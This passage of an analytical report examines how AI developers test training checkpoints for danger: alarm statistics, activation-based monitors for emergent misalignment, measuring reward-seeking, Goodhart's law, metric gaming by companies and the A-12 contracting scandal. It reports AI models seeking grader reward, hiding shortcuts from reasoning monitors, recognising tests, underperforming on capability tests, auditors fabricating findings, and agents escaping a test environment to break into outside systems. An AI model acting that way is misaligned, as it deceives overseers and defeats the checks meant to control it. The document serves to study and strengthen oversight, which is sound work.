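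A company that doesn't know how correlated its checkpoints are can divide its 5% false-alarm limit by 20 and allow each test a rate of 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% whatever the correlation, but each test will miss more real dangers. If a danger raises the score by three standard deviations, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches it 91% of the time, and a test with a 0.25% rate only 58%. To find a lower alarm threshold that still meets the 5% limit, the company could run its tests on stored checkpoints from an old run that turned out to be harmless and count how often false alarms occurred together.

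Checkpoints differ from interim analyses in a drug trial because the model changes during training. A good result at the fifth checkpoint is therefore weak evidence about the fifteenth, whereas each interim analysis measures the same drug's effect more precisely. Trial committees also commonly require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, and pausing a training run over a safety alarm resembles stopping a trial for harm.

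### The cost of an alarm

How sensitive the alarm should be depends on the costs of a false alarm and a missed danger. Suppose a review costs $5 million, including idle hardware, a missed danger costs $5 billion, and a review reliably catches the danger. A review is then worth holding whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 1,000 ($5 million ÷ $5 billion). These figures are invented, but any estimate in which a miss costs far more than a review favours a sensitive alarm.

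When dangerous checkpoints are rare, most alarms can be false. If one checkpoint in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, only about 15% of its alarms are real. Staff who have seen five out of six alarms turn out to be false may start to ignore them. If the company acts only when a second, independent test with the same error rates also raises an alarm, about 77% of these double alarms are real, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rises from 10% to 19%. It therefore makes sense to start a review after the first alarm and use the second test to help decide on a long pause.

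Automated auditors, AI models that question other models in search of bad behaviour, can also raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained one with two simple rewards, one for how concerning its findings were and one for finding a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare pairs of investigations worked better, but Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare. A company that tests its auditors only on dangerous models would not notice this fault.

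### A monitor for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho et al., 2026) tests whether a monitor can detect this at checkpoints and reports unusually complete error rates.

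The study used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, which included risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. With three random seeds for each combination of model and test dataset, there were 36 test runs of 13 checkpoints each, or 468 checkpoints in total.

The researchers asked the model at each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. They excluded refusals, incoherent answers and stray code, and counted any remaining answer below 30 as misaligned. They labelled a checkpoint "dangerous" if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. With 72 usable answers, that takes at least five misaligned ones, so chance can change the label of a checkpoint near the threshold. A model that gives misaligned answers 4% of the time would be labelled dangerous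 in about 16% of such tests, and one that gives them 10% of the time would be labelled safe in about 14%.

The monitor uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, instead of its answers. For each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, the researchers compared activations under instructions to show the trait with activations under instructions to do the opposite, and used the difference as the direction for that trait. At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along the seven directions since the start. A random forest, a type of statistical model, then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these movements.

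This monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. An alarm based on the training loss missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of safe ones, which is good evidence against using loss as a risk indicator during fine-tuning.

However, the monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Because it takes few resources to run, it could still help choose which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

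### Thresholds that don't carry over

In a further experiment, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on answers to prompts about extreme sports. Half of the 24 runs used reckless answers and half used safety-conscious answers to the same prompts. Only the reckless answers pushed models past the 6% line. Along with the random forest, the researchers tried a simpler detector based on ridge regression, a form of straight-line fitting:

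| Model | Ranking accuracy | Safe checkpoints flagged | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 7 of 52 | 0 of 26 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.993 | 0 of 70 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 1 of 49 | 0 of 29 |

Ranking accuracy (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one from the same model. The simple detector ranked Mistral's checkpoints perfectly but flagged every safe one as dangerous, and it ranked Qwen's almost perfectly but missed every dangerous one.

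This can happen because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while an alarm depends on whether a score crosses the threshold. If one model's safe checkpoints score 7 to 9 and its dangerous ones score above 12, a threshold of 6 flags all of them, including the safe ones. If another model's safe checkpoints score below 2 and its dangerous ones score 3 to 5, the same threshold flags none. The random forest did far better, with one false alarm on Mistral's 45 safe checkpoints, but it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous ones.

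Results on larger models were equally uneven. The researchers applied the random forest to two 14-billion-parameter models without recalibrating it. It found every dangerous checkpoint of Phi-4 but missed all 55 from the larger Qwen model. After they recalibrated it on that model's own training runs, it missed nine. Even rewording the instructions that defined the seven traits raised the original monitor's miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8%, although its ranking accuracy hardly changed.

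A company shouldn't carry a threshold from one model to the next without checking it, even if the indicator worked well before. But to recalibrate the threshold, it needs dangerous examples from the new model. In one analysis, Nghiem and colleagues excluded the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from the calibration. This left three of the four models with at most three dangerous checkpoints each to calibrate on, and in testing the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint from those three models. A frontier company could train contained copies of an early checkpoint to misbehave and set its threshold from them, though this takes time and carries some risk.

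It could also look for changes within a run, as the cumulative-sum rule does, since the order of a model's own checkpoints seems more trustworthy than their absolute scores. This works only for problems that develop during the run. When the researchers started from models that were already misaligned, a monitor calibrated on clean models never raised an alarm. Their results also come from small models and supervised fine-tuning, and don't show whether the method would work in RL or on a model that hides its behaviour.

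### What changes during reinforcement learning

In RL, a program called a grader scores the model's work. Developers want the model to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to tell apart from the intended behaviour because the two look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

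Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished reward-seeking from concern for developers' wishes by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model that cared only about its developers' wishes would follow the leadership in both cases.

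The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An ordinary honesty test could have misled the company. If it had tested only models that believed the grader rewarded honesty, it would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that RL was making the model more honest. In fact, the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the earlier checkpoint's on what it thought would be rewarded.

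Two checkpoints can't establish a trend, but the team also tested more stages of the run on 14 coding evaluations, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the result changed comparatively little, which suggests the method wasn't merely detecting a general change in how models respond to the documents. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. Each copy trained on only about 20 million tokens, so a company could repeat the test several times during a run.

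Evolutionary biology offers an explanation of how such a trait can spread when nobody rewards it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, recover the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection. In its simplest form, for a trait that each attempt either has or lacks:

change in the trait's share = p × (1 − p) × (extra success rate with the trait) ÷ (average success rate)

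Here p is the share of attempts that have the trait. Suppose a model looks for clues about the grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time and the rest 50%, for an average of 53%. The share grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ 0.53, or about 5 points, to 15%. If each round of training reproduced the successful attempts this way, more than half of attempts would have the trait after five rounds. Soubki and colleagues found that their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during RL.

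Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) aims to identify which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition. They want developers to be able to remove the cause of a misaligned trait, and they want to settle by measurement questions that researchers have mostly debated in words. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified mathematical model to suggest that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely. This is plausible, because working out what the grader rewards can raise a model's score in every environment, unlike a trick that works in only one.

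If these equations hold for frontier models, a company could forecast a risk indicator before RL starts and treat a departure from the forecast as a warning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes close to this. It uses a few dozen groups of scored attempts to predict how a behaviour will change, based on how common the behaviour is before RL and how its reward compares with that of the alternatives. The same method predicted the gain in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The report also found that the frequency of behaviours relevant to alignment can change dramatically during RL, so a safety test just before RL cannot replace later ones.

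Such forecasts are weakest for rare traits. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time. Yet with the same advantage as in the example above, it would spread to more than half of attempts in about 20 rounds. Monitors can also get worse during training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that when developers build a monitor's verdicts into the reward, a monitor that works early in training may later fail to detect cheating.

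### Tests that underestimate ability

A low score on a dangerous-capability test may understate what the model can do. The testers may have prompted it badly, given it too few attempts or left out a tool that a real attacker would use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a set of simulated cyberattacks. An attacker who could make 20 independent attempts at each task and recognise a success would solve about 88% of them. Repeated attempts usually help less than this because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks each time, but a score from one attempt can still be far too low.

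Tests understate a model's abilities most at early checkpoints, because a model fresh from pretraining has had little practice at following instructions or using tools. RL and longer reasoning put o1 about 14 points, or a year's progress, ahead of GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company that tested only the base model could miss a gain of that size.

Companies can allow for this with a safety margin. If the limit is 170 on the index, and later training might add 15 points and better tools another 5, the company should act when a checkpoint reaches 150. This margin is in addition to any margin for progress between tests, such as the one in Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. The drawback is that, at 14 points a year, a 20-point margin would trigger action about 17 months before the best models reached the limit.

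Better testing can justify a smaller margin. Testers can fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on similar tasks, give it good tools and many attempts, and let outside experts try to raise its score. A company could also retest last year's stored checkpoints with this year's methods. If scores rise by 12 points, a margin of 5 points would have been too small last year, and probably still is.

### When a low reading is weak evidence

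On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. As a best guess, METR agreed with Anthropic that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, left out of the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

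That last doubt matters most for checkpoint tests, because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose reviewers start with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and their tests give a reassuring result for 95% of safe models but also for 60% of dangerous ones. A reassuring result then lowers the chance of danger only to about 6.6%. If the tests gave that result for just 5% of dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

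METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic also weakens as models improve. If limited capability keeps the risk low, a company needs accurate capability tests to know when that protection is running out, and those tests are the most vulnerable to poor prompting and equipment.

### How to test the tests

Companies could largely settle how reliably their checkpoint tests detect danger by running blind trials. Before a major run, one team would make copies of a checkpoint, train some of them to have a dangerous skill or habit inside strong containment, and give the others a similar amount of harmless training. Evaluators who didn't know which copies were which would apply the company's usual tests, with thresholds fixed beforehand, and then publish how many dangerous copies they missed and how many harmless ones they flagged.

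To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 5% of dangers, evaluators would need to run such a trial on at least 59 copies and, with 59, detect the danger in every one. They should also test copies from several stages of training, to measure how early the test detects the danger, and repeat the trial for each new generation of models. Evaluators embedded in the company could do this well, since Charnock and colleagues want them to assess whether models remain aligned throughout their life cycle and whether current alignment methods will keep working on more capable models.

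Planted dangers may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trial should include copies trained to resist detection. Rosu and Wang cite the AuditBench benchmark, on which current auditing systems largely failed against models trained this way. Whenever a finished model causes a real incident, the company should also run its old tests on the stored checkpoints from that model's training run to find out when, if ever, the tests would first have raised an alarm.

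## What happens when the measures are gamed

A checkpoint test can give a wrong answer because of bad luck, poor design, or manipulation by someone who benefits from a particular result. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts that the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in data tends to break down when people use it to control something. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A limit on training runs turns an indicator into a target for every company near it.

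### How a target spoils a measure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided these failures into four types. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the definitions.

Regressional failure happens when the measure tracks the goal imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a tall team that includes some poor players. High test scores are also partly due to luck. If half the variation in scores comes from ability and half from chance, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably only about 5 points above average in ability. A statistician can correct for this, so it is the easiest failure to handle.

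Extremal failure happens when people push a measure outside the range where it worked. Moderate exercise makes most people healthier, but running ten hours a day would injure them. A relation between loss and capability that held for models with losses above 0.76 could likewise stop holding at 0.68.

In causal failure, the measure and the goal rise together only because something else drives both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, but a model rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no better.

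Adversarial failure involves deliberate manipulation, as when a student gets the exam questions beforehand. The language models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and according to the paper, its scaling laws may no longer hold once models can.

The harm from pressure on a measure depends largely on rare, large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a very simple case, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher measure still tends to mean a better result, though the improvement is smaller than it looks. But if the errors have a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher measure goes with a worse result among the top scores.

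Suppose 1,000 models take a test whose scores are usually off by two or three points, but five mediocre models were trained on the answers and score 40 points higher as a result. The test still ranks most models about right, but those five may take the top five places. A limit for pausing training applies at the extreme end of the scale, so an indicator's good average accuracy is little evidence that it is accurate there.

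### Manipulating earned value

Contractors had reasons to improve their numbers long before AI companies did. One technique is to load credit onto early tasks. In the earlier example, a contractor agreed to lay 100 kilometres of cable for $100 million, and each kilometre actually cost $1.25 million. Suppose the contractor had budgeted $1.5 million for each of the first 20 kilometres and $875,000 for each of the other 80. The total would still be $100 million, but the cost performance index (CPI) would look very different at first:

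| Kilometres laid | Spent | CPI with an even budget | CPI with a front-loaded budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $25 million | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 40 | $50 million | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 60 | $75 million | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | $125 million | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Front-loading only delays the bad news, but that may be enough if the customer decides at 20 kilometres whether to order more cable.

Contractors can also exaggerate how much of a task they have finished. If a crew has spent $6.25 million on a $10 million work package and is half done, the package's CPI is 0.80. If the manager reports it as 80% complete, the CPI becomes 1.28. The exaggeration usually becomes apparent when the package stays at 90% for months. It is harder to exaggerate when progress is measured by counting kilometres of cable than by asking a designer how far along a design is.

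A new plan can remove an overrun from the record. After building 32 kilometres and spending $40 million, the contractor could ask the customer to approve a budget of $125 million and to value the finished work at what it cost. If the customer agreed, earned value and actual cost would both be $40 million, so the CPI would return to 1.00 with no change in the work. This is why the Nunn-McCurdy Act compares costs with the original baseline as well as the current one.

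### The A-12

The A-12 was a carrier-based stealth bomber that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing for the US Navy. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), the two firms won the contract in January 1988, with a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. They would have to pay any cost above the ceiling. They promised eight test aircraft, with the first to fly in June 1990.

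As early as August 1989, staff of the Pentagon's comptroller used a draft budget document to warn of overruns and delays. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* describes another report on the aircraft's problems that officials filed away and forgot. Secrecy made such warnings easier to overlook, because the Pentagon's cost analysts had no access to the programme's data.

*The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) is an insider's account by Wayne Abba, who was the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance. Pentagon analysts got access to the A-12 contract on 26 March 1990, during a review of four major aircraft programmes. One of Abba's colleagues concluded on the first day that the contract was a disaster. Abba's supervisor, Gary Christle, checked the analysis and reported that costs would exceed the ceiling by at least a billion dollars. The contract was also at least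 a year behind schedule.

John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, heard this on 4 April. Nine days later he called the two firms' chief executives. General Dynamics allowed for an overrun of $100 million to $300 million, which it said the firms could absorb, while McDonnell Douglas still expected to stay within the ceiling. Betti then told the defence secretary that the A-12 had a cost risk and a tight schedule, but he didn't name a specific problem.

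On 26 April the secretary announced that the programme would continue, with 620 aircraft for the Navy instead of 858. On 31 May the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they couldn't absorb the overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Cost of the development contract |
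|---|---|---|
| Early 1990 | Navy and both contractors | Within the $4.78 billion ceiling |
| March 1990 | Pentagon cost analysts | At least $5.8 billion |
| April 1990 | General Dynamics | $4.9 billion to $5.1 billion |
| September 1990 | Government, for calculating payments | $5.35 billion |
| January 1991 | Contractors | $5.4 billion |
| January 1991 | Navy | $7.5 billion |

The last two figures come from GAO's *Naval Aviation*. If the Navy's final estimate was right, even the analysts' alarming figure was well over a billion dollars too low.

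The Navy's official inquiry reported in November 1990 that the existing controls could have identified the problems if people had operated them properly. By Abba's account, it found that both firms had excellent cost control systems and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but that no manager relied on the analysts' reports. One admiral suppressed the bad cost figures so they wouldn't distract a senior official from approving the next stage. The inquiry also found that the contractors should have reported the expected overrun during the review, and that the Navy's programme manager had underestimated what the data implied.

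Abba is not a neutral source, because Christle served on the Navy's inquiry team and drafted the inquiry's passages on cost analysis. But the Department of Defense Inspector General, whose office did a separate review, judged the inquiry's account of events accurate. The Navy's team considered Betti's actions appropriate, while the Inspector General faulted him for accepting general assurances without making the Navy and the contractors show what was wrong with the analysis. Betti, who had regarded Christle as "a new kid on the block" on A-12 data, resigned in December.

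The same audit shows how much an estimate can change without anyone falsifying a measurement. For the quarter that ended in June 1990, General Dynamics reported a loss of $450 million on the aircraft and McDonnell Douglas reported none, although they shared the work about equally and followed similar accounting procedures. McDonnell Douglas had cut about $390 million from an earlier cost estimate, partly by counting on future savings that the Inspector General called vague and unsupported. It had also treated claims it had not yet submitted to the government as income.

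Auditors also calculated that the government had overpaid the contractors by $227 million. Most of the overpayment occurred because the firms had based their bills on an unacceptable estimate of the final cost, and contracting officers at the plants had not compared the bills with the physical progress of the work. GAO's *Defense Contracting* describes a similar weakness beyond the A-12. Officers on the contracts GAO reviewed had not routinely used the most timely data to spot overruns.

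In December the contractors asked for another $1.4 billion, partly to cover costs they expected as late as 1994. The Inspector General considered this merely a proposal to restructure the contract, which would have erased the overrun by raising the price. The defence secretary refused to ask Congress for more money to rescue the firms, and on 7 January 1991 the Navy terminated the contract.

Earned value itself remained reliable in this case. People instead distorted the estimate at completion, which includes a judgement about the future, as it was passed up to the officials who had to decide. The same kind of distortion could happen at an AI company with accurate loss logs and test scores if the team that wants to continue a run also writes the summary for the reviewers. Reviewers therefore need to get the raw results from someone outside that team.

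### When a company gains by looking weak

A company near a cap on AI capability wants its model to look worse than it is, unlike the A-12's managers, who wanted their programme to look better. In 2026 OpenAI's held-out loss was falling by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, a company that overstated its loss by 0.03 would gain about ten more weeks of progress before it appeared to reach the limit.

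Kaplan thinks a company could do this with almost no downside. As 机器之心 reports his argument, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning (RL). Neither customers, who don't choose models by their loss, nor the company's own staff would notice the difference. The company might do this without intending to cheat, because a cap would give it less reason to choose methods that lower the measured loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) likens gaming the measure to deliberately getting a low mark.

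Kaplan thinks a general capability index is harder to lower because it combines scores on tasks that customers care about. To get a lower score, a company would have to make a worse product, which would hurt its sales, or lie about the results, which an auditor could more easily detect.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how loss can mislead. A company could build an extremely capable model that never produced the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss would be infinite on any text with a Z in it. If the model gave those tokens a tiny probability instead of zero, so that each added 100 to the total loss, and one token in 1,000 contained a Z, the average loss would rise by 0.1. That is almost as much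 as OpenAI's loss fell between February and November 2026.

People disagree about how serious this weakness is. Commenting on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity "very Goodhartable", since a company could surely raise it while barely hurting the abilities it cared about. Manheim, who wrote the post and helped define the four types of failure, replied that a pretrained model's perplexity is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives. He conceded that a company could distort it quite easily if it set out to sabotage the result on a particular dataset. His reply suggests that perplexity is fairly robust when companies act in good faith but weak against deliberate cheating.

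Kaplan's claim that a high loss doesn't hurt a company may also become less true. Since OpenAI and Anthropic published their curves, outsiders have read falling losses as a sign of strength, so investors or recruits might be put off by a high one. But this would restrain a company much less than losing customers would, and the company could always tell investors privately that the model was better than its loss suggested.

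### Tuning after the measurement

Kaplan's contrast between loss and a capability index depends on when the model is measured. A company could finish most of its RL, submit the model for testing, and run the last and most effective stage afterward. If the limit is 175 on the index, a model that scored 173 when tested might reach 180 after another week of training. The company would have reported its score accurately but released a model above the limit to customers.

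The same tactic works on loss. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the parameters settle and reduces the loss. If a model's loss was 0.73 before this step and 0.69 after it, a company not allowed to go below 0.70 could report the first number and lower the learning rate during the next stage of training instead.

Once a model is released, outsiders can rerun the index on the version customers use and find the missing seven points. An internal model has no customers to disappoint, and its users are the company's own researchers, who would have the fully trained version. The commercial restraint is therefore weakest for the unreleased models that could do most to speed up AI research.

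A company could also lower its model's score without lying or making the product worse, by testing the model with less time to reason or fewer tools and reporting those settings accurately. On Anthropic's index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but some of that gap could arise because Anthropic used its best internal settings only for its own models.

A rule can close much of this gap by applying to the version in use, including internal use, with the strongest settings available to anyone. Any further training would then require a new test. Larsen and colleagues point out that it may still be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once because this works better, and raise the ordinary loss as a side effect. An auditor can't easily tell this from a deliberate trick. It would be better to judge the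 result than the motive, for example by giving every model the same brief training on ordinary text before measuring its loss. This would undo crude tricks, but perhaps not a handicap the company had trained in deeply.

A company can also obey the limit but stockpile its best methods instead of using them. No measurement of existing models would detect this. Larsen and colleagues worry that the stockpiled methods could leak to rivals, or let the company catch up very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They would therefore limit research on better pretraining algorithms as well as the training runs.

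### When a company gains by looking strong

Companies have an incentive to inflate scores when they advertise a model, because a high score on a well-known benchmark attracts customers and investors. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without having seen the answers, but the answers to a fifth of all the questions were in its training text. It gets all of that fifth right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 68%. The company may not have intended this, since public questions spread across the web and into training data.

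Choosing the best result has a similar effect. If a company tests ten equally good versions of a model on a benchmark with a random error of 2 points and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average, even though the company hasn't falsified it.

When a company must stop training at a capability limit, an inflated score is the safer mistake because it makes the company stop too early. Inflated scores are more dangerous when people use benchmarks to judge how well a safeguard works, or when a company inflates its old model's score and then measures the new one honestly. If the old score was 8 points too high, a 10-point improvement would look like 2 points, and an alarm based on the rate of progress might not go off.

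Companies have an incentive to show high scores to customers and low scores to regulators, but these incentives can restrain each other. A regulator could apply the limit to the highest score a company gave to customers, investors or the press, which would force the company to choose between looking strong and looking weak. This would work for a capability index, but much less well for loss, which few companies advertise.

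### When training changes what a model reveals

A measure can also degrade without anyone at the company intending it, because training rewards the model for scoring well on it. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in its written reasoning 90 times, and its developers then penalise every mention. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training reinforces both. If it ends up taking 80 shortcuts and mentioning 40, anyone monitoring the reasoning will see mentions fall by 56%, although shortcuts fell by only 20% and unmentioned ones rose from 10 to 40.

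In this invented case, a monitor that found every openly discussed shortcut would miss one in ten shortcuts before the penalty and half afterwards. The safety team could correct for this only if it had another way to find the hidden shortcuts. Hu and colleagues warn of the same danger when developers build a monitor's verdicts into the reward.

Capable models may also notice that they are being tested, and Claude Fable 5.2 showed the most such awareness of the four models in Kaplan's comparison. Suppose a model raises the possibility of a test in 95% of its alignment evaluations. It might not be sure of this or behave differently as a result, but in a set of 300 tests, only 15 would show no sign of suspicion. If the model behaved well in all 15, its true rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

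It would help to know how often a model that suspects it is being tested also suspects this during ordinary work. If it did so in 95% of real tasks, its behaviour in the tests might still be representative, but if it did so in only 5%, a good test result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Models can also underperform on tests of ability, so a low score on a dangerous skill may understate what the model can do.

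### Remedies

Undisclosed tests are the most direct protection against inflated scores, because a company can't train on questions it has never seen. OpenAI's private code offers this protection only against other developers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for all the leading companies. The dataset would have to be larger than OpenAI's small sample. Secret questions do little against a company that has deliberately weakened its model overall, or against a model that recognises a test from its form.

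Using several indicators makes the measures harder to game because a company has to distort them all consistently. The A-12 offers some evidence for this, since the contractors' very different reports of their losses helped prompt the Inspector General's review, and each figure might have gone unnoticed alone. For AI, an evaluator could predict a model's index score from its base model's loss and release date, using a relation like the one Ivanov fitted, and investigate any model that scored far above the prediction. Honest companies would also trigger this check, as OpenAI would have with o3, whose high score came from RL. The evaluator would have to ask how much RL the model had received and check the answer against the training logs.

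The indicators also need to measure different things. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) calls for checkpoints to test whether a model completes tasks and respects access limits in an isolated environment. These tests would catch a capable model with a misleadingly high loss, but they would be less reliable if the model recognized that it was being tested. Such recognition affects loss far less.

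Keeping some measures out of training removes the model's incentive to distort them. Rosu and Wang's automated auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings when training rewarded it for them, which is some evidence that this matters. We can't tell from their experiment how large the effect would be for a frontier company's safety tests, but the direction is what Goodhart's law predicts. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety score has also used that score as a target, even though the score never entered the reward. It could set aside a second group of safety tests to use only after it has chosen.

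Outside audit has the most detailed record, with mixed results. Pentagon analysts recognised the A-12's problems on the day they first saw the data. Government auditors and contracting officers had worked at both plants all along and failed to act on the same kind of information. The difference seems to be whether the auditors were independent of the programme and used the data they had. Analysts also needed someone who would listen, which the A-12's analysts only partly had. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would need access to raw data and a way to report directly to whoever can stop a run. When the measure is training loss, Larsen and colleagues would have technical auditors read the training code and datasets and try to recover the model's hidden abilities through further training.

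Penalties after the A-12 were modest. The Navy's secretary censured and reassigned two senior officers and asked a third to retire early, but the programme manager stayed on the list for promotion to admiral. Abba credits the episode with better cost management later, and reports that overruns on the 115 largest defence contracts averaged only 5.5% in April 2000. Those contracts were 60% complete on average, and nobody knows how they would have gone without the scandal, so this is weak evidence that the penalties worked.

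A fine has to be large if detection is unlikely. If hiding a model's strength is worth $500 million to a company and an auditor has a 10% chance of finding out, a fine deters only if it exceeds $5 billion. Better audits make smaller fines effective. The penalty should be for false or withheld reports and never for honestly reporting bad news, since that would give staff another reason to hide it. The Navy's inquiry recommended positive incentives for managers who disclosed the full range of risks in their programmes.

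Outside access to raw data deserves priority among these remedies because the others mostly depend on it. Unless auditors can see the logs, they can't tell whether a company kept a safety test out of training, tuned a model after the measurement, or chose unhelpful settings.

An experiment could test Kaplan's claim that loss is easy to distort. A company would take several copies of a checkpoint and finish training half of them normally. A separate team would finish training the others, trying to make their losses look as high as possible without weakening the final models. All the copies would then get the same RL and take the same index tests. If the disguised copies had losses 0.03 higher but equal index scores, Kaplan would be right. The team could next try to lower a finished model's index score while preserving its usefulness to researchers inside the company. In both parts, outside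 auditors who didn't know which copies were disguised would try to identify them. Companies would learn which measure is harder to distort, and regulators would learn how often auditors detect the distortion.

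## When AI companies have paused training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some of their most advanced training because of safety concerns. They reacted to incidents, to the possibility that a model had reached a predefined capability level, and to bad behaviour that staff noticed during a run. Neither has said publicly that it acted because a measurement differed from its forecast.

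### OpenAI's pause

In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment while working through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

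According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. The company had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every model that used tools. Better capability forecasts might therefore not have helped much, because OpenAI already had suitable safeguards but wasn't using them everywhere.

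The next warning concerned Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

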